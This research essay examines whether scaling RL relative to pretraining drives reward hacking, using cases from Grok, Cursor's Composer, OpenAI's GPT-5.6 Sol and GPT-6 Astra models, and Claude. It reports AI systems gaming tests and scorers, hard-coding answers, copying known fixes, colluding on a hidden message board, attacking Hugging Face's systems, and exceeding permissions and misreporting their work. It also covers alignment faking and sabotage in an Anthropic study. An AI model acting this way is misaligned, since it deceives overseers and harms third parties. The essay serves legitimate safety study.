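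Evidence on reward overfitting is indirect. During RL, Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from single digits to about a quarter of the questions without tools, and xAI reported smooth gains throughout. Lambert, who writes about AI models, called it "an o3 class model" in *xAI's Grok 4* (2025), despite what he said was ten times the RL compute. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* notes criticism of its coding ability and of how easily users could get around its safeguards. Reward overfitting would produce strong exam results with less impressive everyday use, but so would choosing favourable benchmarks or spending less effort on the ordinary requests that users care about.

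xAI also reported a result from a less exam-like task. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, Grok 4 ended with an average of $4,694 over five runs, against $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for people. This is some evidence against narrow overfitting, although the measure is money and gives no information about how the model earned it. That is the detail one would want, given Hubinger's concern about rewarding profit over long periods.

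At the launch, xAI researcher Tony Wu said that RL needs difficult problems with a reliable signal of right and wrong, and that such problems become scarcer as the model improves. Epoch AI had warned of the same shortage, which could cause overfitting later. xAI's move into many more domains before training Grok 4 would have reduced this risk.

Outsiders could hardly observe drift because xAI hid Grok 4's reasoning from users. Simon Willison's *Grok 4* reported soon after the release that the model sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial topics. Few people would do that, but the habit might have come from instructions, the training data or the model's inference about who owned it, and nothing connects it specifically to RL. The most notorious behaviour of that summer, antisemitic posts praising Hitler, came from Grok 3, according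 to Buntz. Grok 3 had a tenth of Grok 4's RL compute if the reported tenfold increase is right.

### RL in later Grok models

In the launch post, xAI said it planned to keep scaling RL and to extend it from checkable problems in controlled settings to complex real-world ones, where the reward is harder to specify. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes one response. A language model judges how serious any harmful behaviour in a rollout is, and the rollout's reward is reduced accordingly. xAI applies this penalty both in tasks designed to provoke the behaviour and in several ordinary training environments. The penalty changes the incentive without reducing the amount of RL. But the judge is also a learned model, so the policy could learn to hide the behaviour from it instead of avoiding the behaviour.

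By July 2026 SpaceXAI's engineers routinely dealt with reward hacking. The company tests Grok 4.5 on tasks that its own engineers face, including diagnosing reward hacking in training runs. It also used controls against reward hacking when measuring the model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, where Grok 4.5 scored 64.7 per cent. In an internal test of whether an agent truthfully reports what it has done, 84 per cent of Grok 4.5's reports were entirely true, compared with 59 per cent for Opus 4.8. These are the developer's own results, and they do not include a comparison with the same model trained with less RL.

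SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with RL on "human and synthetic reward signals", but doesn't state the amount of RL in its description of the training. According to NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 to challenge enterprise coding market*, the company plans to scale RL with a focus on "per-token intelligence", which is close to the improvement Ord thought RL was running out of.

For Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, the company emphasised a longer initial training run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the run included AI-generated data intended to improve reasoning, and that supervised fine-tuning and RL came afterwards. Returning to longer initial training would make sense if RL past parity had begun to yield too little for the compute it used, but a stronger base model also makes later RL more productive. If models that had already been through RL wrote some of the reasoning data, Grok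 4.6 learned some effects of RL by imitation, and its ratio of RL to pretraining compute would count the compute used for that imitation as pretraining.

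## Cursor's Composer: more post-training than pretraining

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Customers can choose among several companies' models for the agent, including Cursor's own, Composer. Cursor builds Composer from open models that other companies have pretrained. In February 2026, seven months after xAI claimed parity for Grok 4, Cursor announced a Composer model whose post-training had used more compute than the pretraining of its base model.

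### What Cursor has disclosed about compute

That model was Composer 1.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company scaled RL 20 times further than it had for Composer 1, on the same base model. Cursor did not name the base model or give a FLOP count. If post-training consisted entirely of RL and used only slightly more compute than pretraining, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose from about 5 per cent for Composer 1 to about 100 per cent for Composer 1.5.

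Composer 2 followed in March. Cursor's announcement did not mention that the model started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and users discovered this themselves. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, replying that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

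Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on the same Kimi checkpoint. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 per cent of the compute went on "extra training and reinforcement learning". The figure appears to come from a chart in Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, since its text gives no compute shares.

Neither share measures RL alone, because Cursor put Kimi K2.5 through continued pretraining before RL. Continued pretraining is more next-token prediction, in this case mostly on code. The Decoder's wording is consistent with this, but the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) assigns the whole 85 per cent to post-training and RL. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, described the model's continued pretraining as "almost sort of pre-training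 scale".

If the base's pretraining counts as 1, Cursor's own training comes to 0.75/0.25 = 3 for Composer 2 and 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7 for Composer 2.5. Call this figure T and the continued pretraining c. RL is then at most T − c, and its ratio to all pretraining, Moonshot's and Cursor's together, is at most

(T − c) / (1 + c).

| Continued pretraining, relative to the base's pretraining | Highest RL ratio, Composer 2 | Highest RL ratio, Composer 2.5 |
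|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Half as much | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Equal | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Twice as much | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Cassano's remark would put Composer 2's ratio near one, about what xAI claimed for Grok 4. Cursor has not disclosed how much continued pretraining Composer 2.5 had, but that model's ratio exceeds one unless its continued pretraining used more than twice as much compute as Moonshot's pretraining.

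In absolute terms, Composer is a much smaller project than Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot pretrained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, the standard formula gives about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, and all of Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 would come to about 1.6 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the lower estimate for Grok 4's RL. Even with twice as many tokens, Cursor's total would be less than half that estimate. If the absolute amount of RL determines how far a model drifts, Composer 2.5 should be a milder case than Grok 4, despite its higher ratio.

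Cursor also does not say whether its shares count FLOP, chip time or money. For R1-Zero, the choice of unit changed the ratio by a factor of several, probably because of idle chips. Cursor reduces idle time by generating rollouts and learning from them simultaneously on separate chips. Cassano says that with efficient software, generating rollouts needs only a third as many chips as learning, which matches the ratio of 2 to 6 FLOP in the formula for RL compute. The choice of unit therefore probably matters less for Composer.

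### Lower pretraining loss and later RL

Cursor bases its case for continued pretraining on an experiment in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The researchers made three versions of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining. Each version then went through a short fine-tuning and an identical RL run. The better a version predicted Cursor's private code before RL, the more reward it earned after a fixed number of RL steps.

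Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, summarises this as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". Three versions of one small model are weak evidence for "reliably". The experiment also measured only reward, so it cannot show whether a better-pretrained model just solves more tasks or also finds more ways to get reward without solving them.

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as its base even though DeepSeek V3.2 predicted the private code better. Kimi K2.5 answered 83 per cent of questions in a test of coding knowledge, against 69 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

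The finding suggests that pretraining and RL do not simply compete for influence over a model. Continued pretraining lowers the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, but if Cursor is right, it also makes each step of RL more productive, so a lower ratio need not mean that RL achieved less.

Cassano says continued pretraining widens the range of things a model can do, and RL sharpens it. According to him, the model improves very quickly in the first phase of RL, because RL only has to make it act as the expert on a web forum rather than the student asking the question. In the second phase, improvement takes a great deal of compute, and the model starts to reason. Cassano says no evidence supports his account of the early phase, but it resembles Hubinger's distinction between RL that draws out an existing persona and RL that builds something new.

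### Gains on Cursor's tests and on public ones

The technical report lists scores on two public coding benchmarks and on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. The scores below come from runs in Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
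| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Twenty times more RL raised Composer 1.5's scores 6 to 9 points above Composer 1's. Composer 2 gained another 17 points on CursorBench, but the table doesn't show how much of that gain came from continued pretraining, RL, or the choice of Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

Composer 2 beat its base, Kimi K2.5, by 25 points on CursorBench and by about 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. But the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is less than a point when measured against Kimi K2.5's self-reported score of 73.0. Some of what Composer 2 learned was probably how to use Cursor's tools. That is legitimate specialisation, since customers use the same tools, but it makes CursorBench a poor guide to how general the improvement is.

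For Composer 2.5, Cursor reports 63.2 per cent on a newer version of CursorBench at an average cost of $0.55 a task. Opus 4.7 at its highest setting scored 64.8 per cent at $11.02. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro. Cassano says Cursor wants all of the model's capacity to serve software engineering inside Cursor, so Composer may have lost other skills, as InstructGPT did during its RL. These results would not reveal such a loss because they are all for coding.

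Cursor also tested whether RL only teaches a model to favour solutions it could already find. It measured the average success rate and the best-of-K rate, which is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. Both rose throughout Composer 2's RL, and Rush takes this to suggest that the model was learning new kinds of solution. The evidence for this is weak, because the best-of-K rate also rises when a model becomes more likely to use a solution it could already find. If its chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts rises from 1.6 to 81 per cent. Byrnes raised the same doubt about Liu and colleagues' claim.

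### New habits during RL

Cursor monitored Composer 2 for new habits during the RL run and sometimes added rewards to counter them. For example, the model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments and to use only its terminal tool.

The comments may have been a way to avoid a penalty. Cursor lowered the reward for long attempts, using a weighted sum of the tokens used for thinking, tool calls and the final message, together with the number of calls and turns. If thinking tokens had a higher weight than tool-call tokens, reasoning inside the code would have been penalized less. Cursor has not published the weights, so this is only a guess.

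Cursor also left out the last step of DeepSeek's reward adjustment, dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, because it can magnify unimportant differences. Suppose half of a group pass their tests and earn 1, while the others fail and earn 0. The adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. If instead every rollout passes, but half earn 0.99 because they were slightly too long, the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1, so training pushes as hard against a few extra words as against failing the tests. Without the division, the push in the second group is a hundred times weaker than in the first.

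Composer 2's RL did include a KL penalty, although Cursor does not give its weight or say which version of the model it measures from. If r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current policy's, the KL divergence is the average of −ln r over tokens sampled from the policy. Many programs instead average (r − 1) − ln r, which gives the same result on average and varies less while the two models are close. But when a token is a thousand times more likely under the reference than under the policy, this formula gives 992, while −ln r gives −6.9. Cursor chose −ln r for this reason. The choice matters only when the policy has moved far from its reference. DeepSeek had to correct a similar fault in V3.2.

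### Exploits in simulated tasks

As Composer 2.5 improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one method, called feature deletion, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has many tests, and Composer must rebuild it. The reward depends on whether the tests for that feature pass.

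Cursor found that Composer 2.5 had used traces left by deleted code. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a tool that checks whether the parts of a program fit together. It worked out the cache's format and recovered a deleted function's signature, meaning its name and the types of its inputs and output. In another task, the model found Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party interface.

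These exploits are milder than o3's rewriting of the clock. A programmer who recovered a lost function this way would seem resourceful, and Composer still had to produce code that passed the tests. But Cursor meant to train the model to rebuild features, and the model could also earn the reward by recovering what was left of the old ones.

Cursor links the exploits to the large number of synthetic tasks and to the model's growing skill. With so many tasks, nobody can inspect each environment by hand for leftovers. In CoinRun, more varied levels cured overfitting, and more varied tasks should likewise keep Composer from memorising particular problems. But each new environment can also contain a new loophole.

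Harder tasks also favour exploits, as the toy update used earlier illustrates. Suppose an exploit always passes. If genuine attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, 20 updates roughly double the odds of the exploit relative to a genuine attempt. If genuine attempts pass only 20 per cent of the time, the same 20 updates multiply those odds by about 660. A developer who keeps raising the difficulty therefore keeps increasing the advantage of any loophole, even if the amount of RL stays the same.

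Cursor found both exploits using AI agents that monitored the training, but it does not say how it closed the loopholes. It did describe another new technique that could help correct a bad habit once someone has noticed it. A rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of them were mistakes. When Composer 2.5 called a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for that message. It then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This gives the model information about each token, which Ord and Byrnes considered the main thing RL lacks, so the same RL compute may change a model more than their estimates imply.

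### Exploits with real users

Cursor also trains Composer on sessions with its customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on CursorBench and other tests, and releases it. In trials of this method on Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.3 per cent more often and sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10 per cent faster.

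In one exploit, Composer learned to make a broken tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any session that contained an invalid call, so those sessions produced no reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1. An honest attempt with probability s of success is then worth 2s − 1 on average, which is negative whenever s is below one half, while a discarded session is worth 0. Training on the failures made honest attempts at hard tasks less probable, and broken calls, which were never punished, took their place. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting sessions with broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration, a broken call is then worth −1, so an honest attempt is better at any s above zero.

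The other exploit was harder to spot because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making an edit. Jackson and colleagues say that editing would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate of edits stabilised. They do not describe the new formula.

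Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits more likely but easier to catch. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing contradicts it, whereas a customer with work to do will complain. The broken tool calls show that user feedback corrects a reward only where the developer's program records it. Customers presumably disliked those sessions too, but Cursor had discarded them, so no complaint could reach the model.

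Neither exploit needed much skill. Like the circling boat in CoastRunners, Composer found behaviour that the reward failed to penalise. In the interview with Cassano, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran much of Composer 2's computing, called live RL the cherry on top of the rest of the training. If the live stage used little compute, the exploits appeared after only modest training on the flawed reward, though the model had already been through a great deal of RL.

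### An audit of the finished model

SWE-bench consists of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the answers often exist online or in a project's recorded history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, tested how much agents gain from this. Cursor ran models in the usual way, and again after deleting the project history and blocking most internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, the largest drop in the study. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0, and Opus 4.6 by less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual the drops were smaller:

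| Model (highest setting tested) | Usual conditions | Restricted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

In one run, Composer 2.5 found the original bug fix in the project's commit history and applied it directly. The drop may overstate such copying, because blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately read. But a separate review of Opus 4.8's transcripts found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro.

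Composer's feature-deletion tasks may have taught it to do this. In both settings, a model can search for remnants of existing code instead of writing the code itself. Cursor has not tested the connection, and other companies' models do the same.

Models also sometimes detect that a situation is artificial. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, found that the installed program no longer had it, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and began looking for the fix. Cassano says, without giving measurements, that models in training can tell a fake environment from a real one and then try tricks they do not use with customers, which is one reason Cursor imitates real sessions so closely.

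### Ratio, reward or a stronger model

The exploits with live users point most clearly to flawed rewards. Cursor traced each one to a particular gap and dealt with it by changing the reward, without reducing the amount of RL. The exploits in simulated tasks also depended on flaws, such as leftover bytecode in the environment that the model could decompile.

Skill explains why the exploits became more elaborate. Composer 2.5's base had presumably learned about file formats and compilers in pretraining, and RL gave it practice in using them. But skill alone does not determine how often a model looks for answers. Opus 4.6 outscored Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual once the leaks were closed, but it had gained almost nothing from them when they were open.

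The case that the ratio of post-training to pretraining matters rests on Composer 2.5, which has both a very high share of post-training and the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The ratios for the Opus and GPT models are unknown, so their drops cannot be compared with their ratios. The same model's behaviour also varies with its settings and instructions. Opus 4.8's drop on SWE-bench Multilingual was 3.8 points at its "high" setting and 9.1 at its maximum, and Jain saw more attempts at cheating when the model was instructed to keep working without stopping.

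Between Composer 2 and 2.5, Cursor increased training compute, the number and difficulty of tasks, and the model's ability all at once, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these changes. Composer 1 and 1.5 would make a better pair because they share a base and differ twentyfold in RL. Running both under Jain's two conditions would show whether the drop grows with RL, although the analysis would still have to account for Composer 1.5's greater ability.

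### The model trained from scratch

In May 2026 Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, a co-founder later said the model would ship within weeks, would not use an open base model, and would have uses beyond coding. By then the estimate had risen to ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models.

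Grok 4.5, which the two companies released on 8 July, fits most of this description. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as jointly trained and as Cursor's first model for more than software engineering. The announcement does not say that the companies trained it from scratch, and it gives neither the total compute nor RL's share. It discloses that an earlier copy of Cursor's code accidentally entered the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left that benchmark out of the announcement.

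According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, this later joint model has a new and larger base than Grok 4.6 and a longer RL run with more problems that take many hours. By the developers' own figures, its scores also rose outside coding, from 48.5 to 56.7 per cent on a test of clinical reasoning and from 15.8 to 19.6 per cent on a legal one. Cursor and SpaceXAI increased both pretraining and RL but did not publish the size of either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratio of RL to pretraining rose or fell.

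## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: undisclosed ratios, reported behaviour

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much compute it uses for RL, so the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is unknown for GPT-5 and its successors and for every Claude model. Both companies have been more open about pretraining and about what their models did wrong. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI cancelled a release after safety tests, and both companies paused some of their RL.

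### What is public about the compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the first such drop in the GPT series. Epoch AI explains the drop with round numbers. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the techniques behind reasoning models, a developer could match that model's performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. In this example, the ratio of post-training to pretraining rises from 1 to 10 per cent, although the post-training budget has not changed.

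Epoch AI thinks OpenAI then scaled up post-training on the smaller model as far as its time, data and compute for experiments allowed, but does not estimate the final ratio for GPT-5.

Late in 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a base model gives to each actual next token in text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common limit on pretraining loss to pace the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that large-scale RL can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index in the last column is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks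 into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The nearly equal losses of the first three models support Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o. If they are right, post-training and tools account for the whole 22-point gain. Anthropic's models show the same pattern with a smaller gain. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

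According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss in OpenAI's chart hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. The chart may be unreliable, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text and changed its tokeniser along the way, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. If the chart is roughly right, OpenAI's ratio of RL to pretraining probably rose until late 2025. Since then it could have risen or fallen, because pretraining has been improving too.

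The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, claims that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 share a base model and that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share another. If so, any rise in the ratio within each pair must have come from extra post-training, but the newsletter gives no compute figures.

Kaplan did disclose that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Grok 4 may have used more than twice that for RL alone. The 10²⁶ figure limits how much RL compute those Claude models could have used, but it doesn't determine the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, which could still be 0.1 or 10.

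### GPT-5.6 Sol: one test, three results

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mainly on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

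| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's real abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of rival models.

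The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 24, which shows how far a score can move from the ability the evaluator meant to test. Reward overfitting involves the same kind of gap, but OpenAI had not trained the model on METR's scorer, so this gap does not show what RL had rewarded. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in its standard agent software, though it warns that prompts and task wording affect the rate. A year earlier, METR had caught o3 tampering with timers and scorers. The new result is consistent with cheating growing steadily with RL, but equally consistent with a growth in skill.

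METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. OpenAI also avoids training against the chain of thought, which would give the model a reason to hide its intentions. METR expected that worse tendencies would have come to light in the same way. It also said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

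### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking skill. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which it has to exploit to retrieve a flag, a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test on several models without the safeguards it puts on its products. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack.

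Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but found a message board that other agents had improvised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

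Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were given could not be exploited. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most activity on the board then focused on deceiving or altering the scoring process, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

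OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a somewhat different emphasis, calling the search for solutions online a primary driver. The two accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass the test any way they could. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Its investigation also left out the models' training, so the evidence about RL comes only from OpenAI.

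OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during an RL run that contributed to the research model. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools became more common as the run went on, and training then reinforced them. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software package. It found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. This was a more aggressive version of Composer's recovery of deleted code. OpenAI illustrates its account with the circling boat from CoastRunners.

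Like the rise in evaluation awareness, this increase happened within a single run, so it is good evidence that exploits can grow with the amount of RL. But the exploits also grew because the scorer rewarded them, and OpenAI claims only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the events of July.

Impossible tasks may have contributed as much to the incident as the length of the run. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Hard tasks also favoured exploits in Composer's training, and these are the extreme case. In the toy model, 20 updates multiply the relative odds of an exploit by about 3,300 (1.5²⁰) if honest attempts never pass, compared with 660 if they pass 20 per cent of the time.

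To address this, OpenAI is adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An honest agent with an impossible task can then earn some reward, so the exploit loses most of its advantage without any reduction in RL.

The agents' behaviour also depended on the software and instructions they ran with. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. Changing those instructions does not change the model's parameters or its compute ratio.

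Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the RL run. OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation from training that let agents work together on shared tasks. Agents on the July message board soon developed their own vocabulary, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen its flag too early and expected the scorer to disqualify it. The Diplomacy agents developed private conventions over long self-play, whereas this jargon spread within days, during a test in which nobody was updating the models. An observer who saw only the messages could easily mistake such habits for drift caused by RL.

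### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and reported that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks that also gave models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of rollouts in RL.

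The drop from 56 per cent to zero in a newer and more capable model suggests that heavy RL does not automatically lead to exploits. But OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes METR's warning about a sudden improvement relevant.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less favourable results before Astra's release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated hacking scenarios Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI ran on a smaller set of tests. In some runs Astra continued even though its instructions restricted it to listed targets. AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and notes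 that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as on how often the model tries. Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3 per cent of the time but failed at some of them. OpenAI also designed its test around the July incident while it was training models against that kind of behaviour, so Astra's perfect score may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in new situations than results from AISI's scenarios.

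GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, was a clearer step backwards. Internal tests found it better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

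Jain also described an improvement in the model, which was less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The July agents had been even more persistent, rarely giving up on tasks that had no solution. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks teaches it to get past obstacles, including missing permissions.

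OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to look for the cause of the problems, then use RL to reward the correct behaviour. If GPT-6 and 6.1 also share that base, the regression must have come from post-training. More RL on the same base would raise the ratio of RL to pretraining further, so OpenAI evidently blames what it rewarded more than how much RL it used.

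### Reward hacking in Claude models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes edited tests to make its code pass, gained its advantage over earlier Sonnets from post-training, if Kaplan's loss figures are a good guide. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic reports that the newer models were less likely to hard-code, which means writing a program that returns the answers the tests expect without calculating them. Averaged over several evaluations, Opus 4 did this 67 per cent less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4 did it 69 per cent less often. These reductions followed Anthropic's repairs to its training environments and rewards. They are relative figures from tests that invite cheating, so they do not show how often the models hard-code in ordinary use.

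*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, describes an experiment on what happens when such repairs are missing. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, either through extra training documents or through its prompt. They then trained it by RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to hack, and at about the same point it became misaligned in unrelated ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When it was asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

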